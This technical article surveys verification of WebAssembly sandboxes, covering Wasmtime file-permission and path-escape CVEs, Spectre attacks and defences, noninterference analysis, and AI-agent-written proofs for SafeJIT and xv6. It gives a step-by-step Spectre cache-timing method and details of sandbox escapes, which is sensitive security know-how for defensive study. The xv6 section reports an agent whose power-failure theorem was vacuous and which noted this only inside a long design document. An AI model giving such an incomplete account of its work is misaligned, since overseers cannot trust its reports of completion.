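Verification made the code faster only indirectly. The researchers kept WaVe simple so that the solver could check it, and simple code is also easier to optimise. Wasmtime, tested in the early version 0.31.0, had extra code for calls that wait in the background. The tests also kept all files in memory. With files on disk, the operating system would take longer and the difference between the runtimes would matter less.

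The contracts take up about 300 lines, compared with 4,646 lines of verified code, and many of them just repeat that some buffer lies in the guest's memory. According to the instructions in the *WaVe* code repository, rerunning the whole proof takes 30 to 60 minutes. But the project has not been updated for newer versions of WASI. As of April 2025, the last change to the code was in October 2023, according to ecosyste.ms' record *Verified Wasm runtime*.

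### A read-only file that a guest could empty

Wasmtime's host functions have no such proof. In May 2026, its developers fixed CVE-2026-47261, a file-permission flaw that is an error in step 5 of the list above.

A Wasmtime host can set separate permissions for a directory and the files in it. For example, it might let a guest create and delete entries in a directory but only read the files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-47261* (2026) explains how a guest could get around the read-only restriction by opening a file for reading with the "truncate" flag, which cuts the file to zero length as it opens. Wasmtime's code for that flag correctly requested write access from the operating system but did not record that the guest was asking to write. The permission check relied on that record, so it allowed the request, and the operating system emptied the file.

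The fix was one line of code. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, based entirely on damage to data, since it reveals nothing to the guest. Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, announced that the developers would delay version 45.0.0 to include the fix.

A runtime with this flaw would still have passed WaVe's proof. The flaw would have violated none of WaVe's three properties, because the file is in the directory that the guest may use and WaVe's effect for a path access does not distinguish reading from writing.

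A developer could strengthen the proof by adding an effect for writing to a file, attaching it to every system call that can change a file, and allowing it only where the guest has write permission. The solver would then reject Wasmtime's faulty code. Whoever describes the operating system would still have to remember that truncating a file counts as writing, the fact missing from Wasmtime's check, but they would have to remember it in only one place.

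Even that would have missed the next failure of the same permission. NVD's *CVE-2026-58494 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, concerns hard links, which give an existing file a second name. When a guest linked a file from a directory with read-only files into a directory where it could write, Wasmtime checked the directory permissions but did not compare the file permissions. The guest could then overwrite the read-only file under its new name. A rule that attaches permissions to paths would permit this, because the write goes through a path the guest may write to. To prevent it, the rule has to attach permissions to the file itself, which requires a more detailed model of the file system than WaVe's.

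### Leaving the directory with a slash

Another Wasmtime flaw, RUSTSEC-2026-0269, lets sandboxed code escape the permitted directory. Its severity score is 8.8 out of 10, and RustSec's *Filesystem sandbox escape when paths or symlinks contain trailing slashes* lists fixes in versions 24.0.13, 36.0.14, 46.0.3 and 47.0.4.

A similar flaw in the programming language Go shows how one character can have this effect. Go's os.Root feature is meant to keep a program's file accesses in one directory. Chainguard's *CVE-2026-39822* describes how a program that opened "symlink/" could follow the link out of that directory. On Unix, a slash at the end of a path means that the path must lead to a directory, so the system follows a link in the last position even if the caller has asked it not to. A runtime that relies on that request for safety won't stop the link from being followed. Wasmtime's flaw probably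 works in much the same way.

This breaks WaVe's file-system isolation, but a proof like WaVe's would not necessarily have caught it. In WaVe's description of the call that opens a file, one flag determines whether the system follows a link at the end of a path, and slashes are not mentioned. If "link/" reached the operating system with that flag, the solver would treat the link as unfollowed, but Unix would follow it. The proof would then be valid for a system that behaves slightly differently from the real one, as with the seven bugs in RockSalt's x86 model. Whether this can happen in WaVe depends on whether its path translation removes the slash.

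Earlier escapes of this kind also came from the runtime and the operating system interpreting a path differently. In Wasmer, a guest could follow a link out of its directory if it asked both to create the file and to write to it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-38358* (2024). Windows reserves some file names for devices, so opening "COM1" reaches a serial port from any directory. Wasmtime blocked those names but missed "COM¹", with a raised digit, which Windows also accepts, according to JuliaLang's *Wasmtime doesn't fully sandbox all the Windows device filenames*. Both bugs break file-system isolation, though WaVe supports only Linux and macOS, so it has no description of Windows that could be wrong.

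Lists of forbidden names are generally fragile. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (November 2026) warned that several archive tools, packaging systems and runtimes compare names byte by byte, while Apple's file system may treat "ß" and "ss" as the same. A program could then overwrite a protected file by spelling its name differently. WaVe's rules do not have this weakness because they depend on links and directory levels rather than on forbidding particular names.

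Some of the string-passing flaws that the Bytecode Alliance disclosed in April 2026 were out-of-bounds accesses, which WaVe's memory property would have ruled out. None of WaVe's properties covers how much of the host's resources a guest may consume. In February 2026, Lutra Security's *Wasmtime WASI implementations are vulnerable to guest-controlled resource exhaustion* reported that guests could make Wasmtime's host functions allocate resources without limit. The fixed versions added limits but left them off by default to avoid breaking existing programs.

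### When the host function is a whole language

The proof of WaVe also does not cover functions that a host adds itself. Some hosts add one far more powerful than any in WASI.

Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to Wasm, and its developers designed it for web pages. It includes a bridge that lets Python code use JavaScript objects and call their functions. In a browser this is fairly safe, because the browser also confines the page's JavaScript. On a server, Pyodide often runs in Node.js, where JavaScript can read files and start programs. Python code that reaches the bridge can then do anything the server process can, even though every Wasm memory access stays within linear memory.

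Grist, a spreadsheet program with Python formulas, offered Pyodide in Node.js as one of its sandboxes. Before version 1.7.9, a malicious spreadsheet opened on a server using this sandbox could run any program on that server (CVE-2026-24002). The developers moved Pyodide to Deno, a JavaScript runtime with its own permission system.

All three of WaVe's properties fail in a case like this. A program started through the bridge can open any file or connection that the server's user account can, and the JavaScript can read and change the host's own objects. Verifying such a bridge function by function would be impractical because it exposes an entire language. A host can remove the bridge, or put a second barrier around the JavaScript, as Grist did.

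### A proof takes the permissions as given

WaVe's theorem takes as given the root directory and the list of network addresses that the host has chosen. If the host chooses a user's home directory, the guest can read the user's private keys and delete their photographs without violating the theorem.

A combination of permissions can be dangerous even if each one is reasonable. For example, a guest that is allowed to read a folder of customer records and connect to one outside server for exchange rates can send the records to that server. This violates neither file-system isolation nor network isolation, because WaVe's policy checks each effect separately and does not track data from a file to a connection.

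The read-only flaw, CVE-2026-47261, shows how much depends on this choice. According to GitLab, Wasmtime's own command-line tool was never vulnerable because it always grants full permissions on the files in every directory it opens. A guest running under it, whether a downloaded plugin or a script that an AI agent had just written, could therefore empty those files without exploiting a bug.

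## What can untrusted code still do when memory isolation holds?

Untrusted code confined to its own memory can still infer secrets by timing its own operations, run forever, or corrupt its own data and return a wrong result to the host.

### How Spectre reads past a bounds check

The hardest of these problems is Spectre, a family of attacks disclosed in January 2018. Spectre leaks secrets through a side channel, in this case timing and caches, rather than through a permitted read.

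When a fast processor reaches a branch whose comparison has not finished, it predicts from past behaviour which way the branch will go, saves its registers and runs ahead. If the prediction was wrong, it restores the saved registers. *Spectre Attacks* (2018) explains that people had assumed wrong predictions could not affect security because of this rollback.

But the rollback leaves traces in the cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose a function checks that an index is within an array, loads the byte at that index, and uses the byte to pick one of 256 entries in a second array that the guest owns. The guest can attack as follows:

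1. It calls the function many times with valid indices, so the processor learns to expect the check to pass.
2. It pushes the array's length out of the cache, so the next check takes a long time to finish.
3. It passes an index that reaches a secret byte outside the array, say 101. The processor guesses that the check will pass and loads the byte.
4. Still running ahead, the processor loads entry 101 of the second array, which brings that entry into the cache.
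5. The check fails and the processor restores its registers, but entry 101 stays in the cache.
6. The guest times a read of each of the 256 entries. Entry 101 is faster than the rest, so the secret is 101.

With guard regions, ordinary Wasm loads have no bounds comparison for the processor to mispredict, but other checks remain. In *Swivel*, Disselkoen, Moghimi and colleagues (2021) attacked the check that Lucet makes before an indirect call. Their guest code made the processor speculatively jump, using an index past the end of the function table, to a host function that returned secret bytes. To keep the demonstration simple, they gave the guest access to timing and cache-control instructions that Wasm does not offer. They argue that a real attacker would not need those instructions.

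A guest can also make the processor mispredict branches in another guest or in the host, causing that code to leak its own data. Predictors identify a branch by only some bits of its address, so a branch in the first guest can train the prediction for a branch in the other code.

### Why the proofs do not cover Spectre

Spectre does not contradict any of the isolation theorems. An ordinary ISA model represents the machine's state as registers and memory, without a cache or speculative execution. When a bounds check fails in this model, execution goes straight to the trap and the load in step 3 never runs. The real processor ends up with the same register and memory contents that the model predicts.

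Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, make this precise. They worked on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and Wasm in Chrome. Let $\mu$ be the full state of the hardware, including caches and predictors, and let $R(\mu)$ be the part that the ISA describes. Two hardware states can satisfy

$$R(\mu_1) = R(\mu_2) \quad\text{but}\quad \text{time}(\mu_1) \ne \text{time}(\mu_2)$$

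where time is how long the same piece of code takes from each state. A proof about ISA states treats the two as identical, but a guest with a clock can tell them apart.

Mcilroy and colleagues added a cache, a branch predictor and a buffer of unfinished instructions to a model of a very simple processor so that they could reason about Spectre. They then sketched a proof of one defence, in which the compiler reserves a register that normally holds 1 and updates it by arithmetic after every branch, so that it becomes 0 on a wrongly guessed path. Every load multiplies its address by this register, so after a wrong guess it reads address 0, where there is no secret. The proof sketch covers only wrongly guessed conditional branches.

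An optimiser may remove such masks as useless work because they change nothing on any path that the ISA allows, and a proof of compiler correctness over an ordinary ISA model would still hold after the removal. In V8, an engineer added an optimisation that unintentionally deleted the masks.

### Masks and fences

Wasmtime's documentation calls its Spectre mitigations "basic". They protect function-table lookups, the jump tables behind switch statements, and explicit bounds checks on memory. For the bounds checks, Cranelift uses the conditional move described earlier, which replaces an out-of-bounds address with zero. Fallin's *PR #4092 Implement Spectre mitigations* (2022) explains that this works because the move needs the result of the comparison as data, and the processor does not predict that result. The same move happened to protect default configurations from CVE-2026-34971.

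A mispredicted indirect jump can still skip the instruction that masks an address. In Wasmtime issue 8175, Fallin proposed giving each guest a quota of mispredictions. If a guest exceeded its quota, the runtime would swap in a copy of the guest's code with fences, which are instructions that stop the processor from running ahead. Another developer pointed out that a few mispredictions could still leak data slowly. Fallin replied that a host would set the quota according to the leak rate it could accept.

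LFI is better protected against a guest that exploits its own mispredictions. Its guards use arithmetic rather than branches, and a load through a protected register is safe wherever a jump lands. A guest could still mistrain the branch predictor to attack another guest or the runtime. Yedidia suggests using a feature of newer Arm processors that keeps each sandbox's branch predictions separate, but could not easily measure its overhead because Linux did not yet support it.

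### Swivel's linear blocks

Disselkoen and colleagues applied a similar discipline to Wasm in Swivel, a modified version of Lucet. Swivel divides the program into linear blocks, which are straight runs of instructions with a jump, call or return only at the end. It masks every memory address in the same block as the access. It also keeps the start of linear memory in a register that the guest cannot change, and masks an index again if the code has reloaded it from the stack. Each block is then safe no matter what ran before it. In exchange, the optimiser can no longer move checks far from the accesses they protect, a practice that had made code so hard to verify with VeriWasm.

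Swivel must also prevent an attacker from jumping into the middle of a block. Its software-only version replaces return instructions with jumps that use a separate stack, and clears the predictor for jump targets whenever control enters or leaves a guest. The hardware-assisted version relies on Intel processors that keep a protected copy of return addresses and stop speculative execution if a predicted jump target lacks a special marker. A similar approach may not work on Arm hosts. In a Wasmtime discussion archived by the Bytecode Alliance, an Arm engineer warned that the hardware checks proposed there raise exceptions, which most processors do not do during speculative execution.

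Software cannot directly clear the conditional-branch predictor, so Swivel offers two other ways to keep one guest from mistraining another through it. The randomised versions place each guest's code at unpredictable addresses, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. The deterministic versions aim to rule it out. The software-only one turns every conditional branch into a computed jump with two possible targets. The hardware-assisted one gives each block a label and compares it with a register. If the processor mispredicts a branch, the two differ and the code sets the base address of memory to zero, so later loads reach only unmapped addresses.

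The table compares Swivel's slowdowns with those of simpler defences. The V8 figures come from Mcilroy and colleagues, and the Wasm fence figure comes from the Swivel paper's own comparison.

| Defence | Slowdown | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| V8, masks on all Wasm memory accesses | 10% to 20% | Jumps that skip the mask |
| V8, a fence at every JavaScript branch | 2.8 times as slow | Loads that run ahead of earlier stores |
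| Wasm, a fence at every jump target | 1.8 to 7.3 times as slow | High cost |
| Swivel, randomised, software only | at most 10.3% | Mistraining of other guests is only harder |
| Swivel, randomised, with hardware | at most 6.1% | The same |
| Swivel, deterministic, software only | 3.3% to 86.1%, average 47.3% | Hyperthreading must be off |
| Swivel, deterministic, with hardware | 8.0% to 240.2%, average 96.3% | Leaks outside the data cache |

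Which version of Swivel has the least overhead depends on the workload. A test web server filled in 4,810 HTML templates a second with ordinary Lucet, 2,900 with deterministic software-only Swivel and 803 with the randomised version, which has to copy the guest's code to a new place for every request. For image classification, which takes seconds per request, randomisation had almost no effect on throughput, while the deterministic version nearly halved it.

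The evidence for Swivel's security is strongest for the software-only design. On an older Intel processor, all three of the researchers' attacks worked against ordinary Lucet, and software-only Swivel stopped them all. The researchers could test the hardware-assisted design only on a newer processor, where just one of the attacks worked against ordinary Lucet. The hardware-assisted prototype also reused block labels and lacked some of the unmapped pages its deterministic version needs. Swivel's security also depends on the compiler being correct and on the host holding no secrets, which is a reasonable assumption for a thin server process but not for a browser.

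### Why a coarse clock is not enough

A read from the fastest cache takes about 3 processor cycles and a read from the next level 12 or more. At 3 GHz, the nine-cycle difference is 3 nanoseconds. Browser makers reduced the precision of their clocks soon after Spectre's disclosure, hoping to hide this difference.

Mcilroy and colleagues show that repetition defeats this. If one trial differs by $\delta$ and the clock is accurate to within $B$, the guest repeats the trial $n$ times before it reads the clock, with

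$$n \ge \frac{B}{\delta}, \qquad\text{for example}\qquad \frac{1{,}000\ \text{ns}}{3\ \text{ns}} \approx 334$$

A coarser clock therefore slows the attack but does not stop it. They argue that this holds for nearly any optimisation, since one that stopped saving time after a fixed number of repetitions would hardly be worth building.

Removing the clock does not work either if the guest can use the network. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' JavaScript and Wasm, freezes its clock while a program computes. In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got around this by sending messages to another server that recorded their arrival times. They could measure time to within hundreds of microseconds even when that server was more than 1,200 km away.

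### Is a separate process the only answer?

The V8 engineers concluded in 2019 that no known combination of software defences could contain Spectre on the processors of the time. They argued that in most languages with a clock, untrusted code can build a routine that reads any address in its own process. Each defence they tried stopped some kinds of processor guess but not others. In the worst case, the processor wrongly guesses that a load does not depend on an earlier store, so the load gets an outdated value, which may be an attacker's integer where the code expects a pointer. They knew of no practical way to prevent this in software. Even perfect protection of guest code would have left millions of lines of C++ in the browser itself unprotected.

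Chrome therefore moved to Site Isolation, in which each renderer process holds documents from at most one site (Google, 2018). This increased Chrome's total memory use by 10% to 13%, according to Packet Storm's *Chrome Adds Ambitious Browser Mitigation For Spectre*. V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* now recommends separate processes to anyone who runs untrusted code, and V8 turns off its own masks by default on platforms where separate processes are expected.

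Cloudflare disagreed, since Workers puts tens of thousands of customers in one process. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Process Isolation* (2021) argued that processes, containers and virtual machines have no complete defence either, and that the realistic goal is to make attacks impractical. The first claim is fair, and Disselkoen and colleagues also note that a guest can mistrain predictions for a victim in another process.

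In 2021, the best known attack on Cloudflare Workers leaked 120 bits an hour, and Cloudflare added a detector that moved suspicious programs into their own process. Schwarzl and colleagues, a team from Cloudflare and the University of Edinburgh, later leaked a login token from a program they controlled on the production service at up to 12 bits a second, with 99% accuracy. At that rate, a 256-byte token takes less than three minutes to leak, compared with 17 hours at the 2021 rate.

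Schwarzl and Pedersen's *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers* gives two reasons why the detector missed the attack. The detector isolated a program only after its run ended, and the attackers kept one run going for hours. It also divided mispredictions by a measure of other processor activity. The attackers' network traffic raised that measure, so the ratio looked normal. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the weakness.

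Cloudflare has since improved the detector, removed many raw pointers from JavaScript's memory, and assigned protection keys to customers' memory, using an Intel feature that blocks access to memory marked with a different key. Schwarzl and Pedersen do not describe either of the last two measures as a complete defense. Intel provides only 16 keys, so in a process with thousands of customers, many must share a key.

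This record supports the V8 engineers on JavaScript, because frozen clocks, time limits and detection did not protect secrets in a shared process. It is weaker evidence about Wasm compiled with Swivel, because the attack exploited type checks on JavaScript objects. But no one has tested Swivel against determined attackers in production, and Lucet is no longer maintained. A host with valuable secrets is safer keeping them in another process and accepting slower calls.

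### Noninterference and Wanilla

Noninterference is the property that secrets do not affect outputs. Write $i_1 =_L i_2$ if two inputs agree on everything public, and use the same notation for outputs. A program $S$ is noninterferent if

$$i_1 =_L i_2 \;\Rightarrow\; S(i_1) =_L S(i_2)$$

for all inputs. Memory isolation can fail in a single run, but noninterference compares two. The formula also expresses integrity if $L$ stands for trusted data, in which case untrusted inputs must not affect trusted outputs.

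*WANILLA* (Scherer, Blaabjerg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first automatic analyser that proves noninterference for Wasm programs without running them. One example is a server function that receives a message with a secret session number. If there is a session, the function calls a trusted function to authorise the request and then overwrites the number with zeros. Finally, it calls an untrusted logging function that can read all of linear memory. In production, the server function skips the first two steps if there is no session.

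The function is safe because the logger receives zeros either way. Many analysers would still reject it because it writes to memory after branching on a secret. Wanilla marks the written values as dependent on the secret, but also tracks what the values can be. Where the two branches meet again, it finds that the session number is zero in every run and removes the mark.

Scherer and colleagues checked 82 smart contracts for badly chosen sources of randomness and report better precision and soundness than two earlier Wasm analysers. They also published a benchmark of 57 Wasm modules with 311 test cases.

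Each result applies to one program, whereas an isolation theorem covers every guest. It also depends on a policy that labels data as secret or trusted and describes the host functions. Wanilla handles Wasm 1.0 and may reject a safe program if its approximations are too coarse. Its definition compares outputs, not running times. In the example, the function does more work and takes longer when a production message has a session, so someone timing it could learn that a session exists.

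For Spectre, the property must include what an attacker can observe while the processor runs ahead. Morales, Patrignani and Reineke (2026), in *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics*, use speculative non-interference, which compares a program's leaks with and without speculation. In simplified form, for any two starting states that differ only in their secrets,

$$\text{leak}(s_1) = \text{leak}(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{leak}_{\text{spec}}(s_1) = \text{leak}_{\text{spec}}(s_2)$$

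so speculation must not reveal anything that ordinary execution keeps hidden. Their framework can combine several kinds of guess, because programs may leak only when these interact. A sandbox proof of this kind would need a model of the processor's guesses, and Mcilroy and colleagues point out that manufacturers keep many of those details secret.

### Running forever and using up memory

A guest that runs only an empty infinite loop satisfies every isolation theorem but can occupy a processor core indefinitely. One of the two main ways runtimes deal with this is an instruction budget, called fuel in Wasmtime. The compiler adds code that counts down as the guest runs, and the runtime stops or pauses the guest at zero. If each instruction uses one unit, a budget of one million lets a four-instruction loop run 250,000 times. The guest stops at the same point every time, but the counting slows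 it down.

LFI's runtime instead uses a timer. The operating system interrupts the guest at regular intervals, and the runtime chooses which sandbox to run next. The guest needs no extra instructions, but the exact point where it stops varies.

Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* counts a loop that escapes Wasmtime's fuel-based pauses as a vulnerability, but not an endless loop in the compiler, even if a malicious program caused it. A host that compiles untrusted Wasm therefore needs its own limit on compile time.

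A limit on processor time is also ineffective if an attacker can keep resetting it. Cloudflare allowed 30 seconds of processor time per invocation, but for one kind of program, each incoming network message counted as a new invocation. The Spectre attackers kept a single program running for more than 20 hours by sending it messages regularly.

Memory also needs a limit, because a guest can grow its linear memory and Wasm 1.0 has no way to shrink it. The host can set a maximum, but this does not cover memory that host functions allocate for the guest. That gap led to the resource-exhaustion flaws of February 2026.

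Finally, a guest may be able to crash the host. Rust programs stop with a panic when they detect certain internal errors, which protects memory but can also end every other guest in the same process. stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime* lists an October 2026 flaw that let a guest trigger a panic by reading or writing zero bytes at an invalid address.

### C programs that overwrite their own data

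Wasm keeps return addresses out of linear memory, so a buffer overflow in a C program cannot overwrite them. But the program's arrays, strings and other stored data share one writable block of bytes. Scherer and colleagues give the example of a game on an eight-by-eight board:

    if (x < 8 && y < 8)
        board[y * 8 + x] = c;
    eval(trusted);

The programmer forgot that x and y can be negative. Suppose the board starts at index 1,040 of linear memory and the seven letters of a trusted command start at index 1,024. A player who sends y = −2 and x = 0 passes the check and writes to 1,040 − 16 = 1,024. Sending x from 1 to 6 with the same y replaces the rest of the command. The program then passes the player's text to eval, a host function that runs its input without checking it. Every write is inside linear memory, so none of them violates an isolation theorem.

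A native program usually keeps such a constant in read-only memory, where the write would fault. According to Scherer and colleagues, *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann et al., 2020) showed that attackers could corrupt any data in linear memory, including constants, and so break assumptions that the original C program relied on. Wasm also lacked the randomised memory layout that makes such attacks harder in native programs. *Walma* (2026) is a recent attempt to detect this kind of corruption.

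Wanilla distinguishes the board from the rest of memory, so it can find the bug in the game and prove the corrected version safe. Declaring x and y as unsigned fixes the bug.

*MSWasm* (2022) instead extends the Wasm language with pointers that a program cannot forge and that carry the bounds of the object they point to. The write to index 1,024 would trap because it lies outside the board. The paper proves that every MSWasm program is memory-safe and that its compiler from C enforces this safety. On the PolyBench-C programs, checking bounds alone added 22% to the running time. Full memory safety, which also stops a program from using memory it has already freed, added 198%. Existing Wasm files would have to be recompiled to benefit, because they don't record where each C object begins and ends.

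The host remains at risk if it uses what a guest returns without checking it. Suppose a browser sets aside 40,000 bytes for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, and the sandboxed image library then reports a size of 1,000 by 1,000. If the browser uses the new size and copies four million bytes, it overwrites other parts of its own memory. MSWasm can stop an attacker from causing this through a memory error in a benign library, but a malicious library can return the wrong numbers without such an error. The browser therefore has to check them itself.

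## Can a whole engine be verified, and what does it cost?

The proofs about Cranelift, vWasm and WaVe each cover one part of a sandbox, largely because proofs take so much human work. In 2026, researchers began to hand most of that work to AI agents. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) describes a small JavaScript engine with a proof that it never crashes on any input. The proof covers all the machine code the engine can generate while it runs.

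### Twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

The effort of verifying software is usually compared with that for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code researchers proved correct in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Ebner adds that about 11 of those person-years went into the proof itself and the rest into frameworks and tools.

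Verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of code took 11 person-years. At that rate, verifying Cranelift's 200,000 lines would take about 250 person-years. This is only a rough estimate, because a compiler and a kernel need different proofs. By comparison, the whole vWasm project took two person-years.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change the economics of verification because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again, without anyone having to read the proof. A person must still read the theorem and decide whether its assumptions match the real machine.

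### What SafeJIT's theorem guarantees

SafeJIT has a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates a program's most frequently used functions into machine code while the program is running. JavaScript variables have no fixed types, so the compiler guesses their types from the values seen so far. For example, if an addition has only received small integers, the compiler emits an integer addition preceded by a guard, a short test that the operands are integers. When a guard fails, the engine returns to its slower interpreter, a step called deoptimisation.

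A compiler that wrongly leaves out a guard may let a program use a number as a pointer. Ebner cites figures showing that every Chrome exploit caught in use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays pages, and that 60% of those bugs were in V8.

Let $\sigma_0$ be any state in which Linux has just loaded SafeJIT's executable, with any arguments and any files. The theorem is

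$$\sigma_0 \to^{*} \sigma \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{exited}(\sigma) \;\vee\; \exists \sigma'.\; \sigma \to \sigma'$$

An unsafe action has no next step, as in VeriWasm's Coq proof. Unsafe actions here include executing an illegal instruction, accessing unmapped or wrongly protected memory, running bytes not marked executable, and making a malformed system call. The JavaScript program is one of the files, so the theorem covers every program an attacker could write.

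The proof starts from the bytes of the executable, and so the C compiler, assembler and linker can be wrong without invalidating it. It also assumes nothing about the results of floating-point arithmetic, because the engine tests each one to make sure that it can't pass for a pointer. Readers must trust:

- models of the RISC-V and x86-64 processors, written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets;
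- a model of a Linux process, including its starting state and the behaviour of the system calls that the engine uses;
- the formal description of how Linux loads the executable or, on x86-64, a script that extracts the code from it;
- Lean's proof-checking core and a compiled checker for results from an automatic solver.

The C library is part of the executable, so the proof covers it too. A proof that leaves such code out can miss serious bugs. kirancodes.me describes fuzzing lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The fuzzer found no memory errors in the proved code, but it found a heap overflow in Lean's own runtime, which was assumed correct in the proof.

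### Proving code that does not exist yet

Most of SafeJIT's machine code is fixed when the proof is finished, but the JIT compiler's output depends on the attacker's program and on the types recorded during interpretation. Ebner's proof therefore has two layers, joined by a Lean function that models the compiler. The function takes a program's bytecode and the recorded types and returns machine code.

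The first layer shows that the returned code is safe for every well-formed program and every record of types. The second shows that the real compiler in the executable writes exactly the same code into memory. The engine then makes that memory executable and never makes it writable again. Before attempting the second layer, the agents ran the Lean function on every compilation in the test suite and compared the results byte for byte, which exposed most mistakes in the model within seconds.

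Suppose a loop adds up the elements `a[i]` of an array. The compiled code checks once that `a` is an array, then skips that check for later accesses in the same stretch of code. The proof must show that `a` is still an array at each of those accesses, because the code reads the array's length and address from `a` without rechecking.

The proof does not have to establish that `i` is an integer. If the compiler wrongly treats `i` as one, the code computes with meaningless bits, but it stores the result as a valid integer and compares every index with the array's length before using it. The program may get a wrong answer, but it does not corrupt memory. Proving only safety let Ebner leave many such facts out of the proof.

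The RISC-V compiler also guesses which variables keep their types throughout a loop. The analysis that makes these guesses is unverified, because the generated code checks each guess on entry to the loop and deoptimises if one is wrong.

### Four weeks and 182 prompts

Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote the engine, the proofs and the tools, with Ebner as the only researcher. The engine has about 6,500 lines of C and the proofs have 485,000 lines of Lean, or about 75 lines of proof per line of C. A first RISC-V version took ten working days. The whole project, including a garbage collector, more optimisations and the x86-64 version, took four weeks. The agents' requests to the language model took 196 hours in total.

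Ebner's 182 prompts total about 17,000 characters, and 68 of them were variants of "Excellent work, please continue!" Others required an expert. For example, on the fifth day, Ebner noticed that the agents weren't using separation logic, which lets a proof about a piece of code deal only with the memory that code uses. The agents then had to convert about 28,000 lines of proof. They could build on earlier work, including parts of an operating-system proof from the same year.

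On x86-64, four short benchmarks ran 2.6 to 9.3 times as fast with SafeJIT's compiler as with its interpreter. Comparison with V8 is difficult because V8 takes longer to start. After subtracting that start-up time, Ebner estimates that V8's optimised code was about 2.9 times as fast as SafeJIT's on an integer loop, about equally fast on array accesses and half as fast on recursive calls. SafeJIT is a small engine that lacks closures, exceptions and most of JavaScript's standard library.

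### Two bugs in a verified engine

SafeJIT had two bugs that its proof initially missed, because the model of the Linux process contained the same mistaken assumptions as the code.

A RISC-V processor may keep old instructions in a cache after a program has written new ones to the same memory, so a JIT compiler must request a cache flush from Linux before running its code. SafeJIT requested the flush but did not check whether it succeeded. If the flush had failed, the processor could have executed leftover bytes from earlier code. The first model had no instruction cache, so the engine was safe within that model. The corrected model marks each newly written byte as stale until a flush succeeds, and a program that executes a stale byte gets stuck. SafeJIT now discards the new code if the flush fails.

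The other bug concerned the size of addresses. SafeJIT packs each JavaScript value into 64 bits. For a pointer, the upper 16 bits record the type and the lower 48 hold the address. The model assumed that Linux places all memory below $2^{38}$, which is true of some RISC-V machines, but on others addresses can reach $2^{56}$. Suppose an object is at address $2^{50}+4096$. Keeping only the lower 48 bits gives

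$$(2^{50}+4096) \bmod 2^{48} = 4096$$

and the engine would access the wrong memory. SafeJIT now refuses any memory that reaches above $2^{47}$.

Ebner found both problems by asking an agent based on a different language model to look for unrealistic assumptions, which took minutes. Once the formal model was accurate, the existing proofs failed at the code that needed fixing.

If a trusted model behaves worse than the real machine, someone will probably notice the error, because a true theorem becomes impossible to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, found an error in the official RISC-V model this way. Their proof failed because the model let one processor core accidentally restore a memory mapping that another had just removed. Errors that make a model behave better than the machine don't show up this way. For WaVe's description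 of Linux and macOS, adding a review by a second agent to random testing would take little effort.

### Why crash freedom is not isolation

SafeJIT's theorem does not model separate guests. Suppose a host ran two customers' programs in one such engine, and a bug let one program write into the other's array. That memory is mapped and writable, so the processor would not fault, and the theorem would still hold.

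The proof establishes stronger facts than the theorem. For example, it shows that every pointer in a JavaScript value leads to a live object of the right kind, which rules out the corruption that most JIT exploits rely on. To extend this to a proof of isolation, someone would have to assign each object to a guest and prove that no guest's code reaches another guest's objects.

SafeJIT's model counts every fault as a crash and omits signals, which Linux uses to report faults to programs. Wasm engines with guard regions rely on faults, so a Wasm proof would also have to model signals and allow faults in those regions. It would have to rule out the more dangerous accesses, which reach host data without faulting.

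### An operating system and 123 libraries

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system they use for teaching. As with SafeJIT, the theorem is about the compiled program, and agents wrote nearly all the proof. It covers eight processor cores, interrupts, disk transfers and sudden power failures. It implies that, apart from a few listed errors, the system can only respond to the command `echo hello world` by printing `hello world`.

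xv6 can also run an unverified program in a sandbox of its own, which relies on the processor's memory hardware. The theorem guarantees that such a program cannot corrupt the kernel or change files, except through files that were already open when it started. It does not guarantee that one process can't learn another's secrets, or that the system ever produces any output.

| | Code | Proof | Lines of proof per line of code | Time |
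|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 | 20 person-years |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | 240 | 102 days |
| SafeJIT | 6,476 lines of C | 485,000 lines | 75 | four weeks |

Even if both xv6 researchers had worked on every one of the 102 calendar days, their total effort would be less than seven person-months. Agents write much longer proofs than people do, partly because they spell out steps that a person would leave to automation.

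The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs. One was a missing instruction-cache flush, the same kind of fault as in SafeJIT, but here the proof revealed it because the model included the cache.

Late in the project, the researchers discovered that their theorem about recovery from power failures was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every reboot, so there was nothing to recover. An agent had recorded this in a long design document that they had not read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether all the work was finished. The proof checker had accepted the theorem because the proof was valid. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. Both projects support this argument.

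In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem applied the approach to 123 widely used open-source libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the libraries' compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

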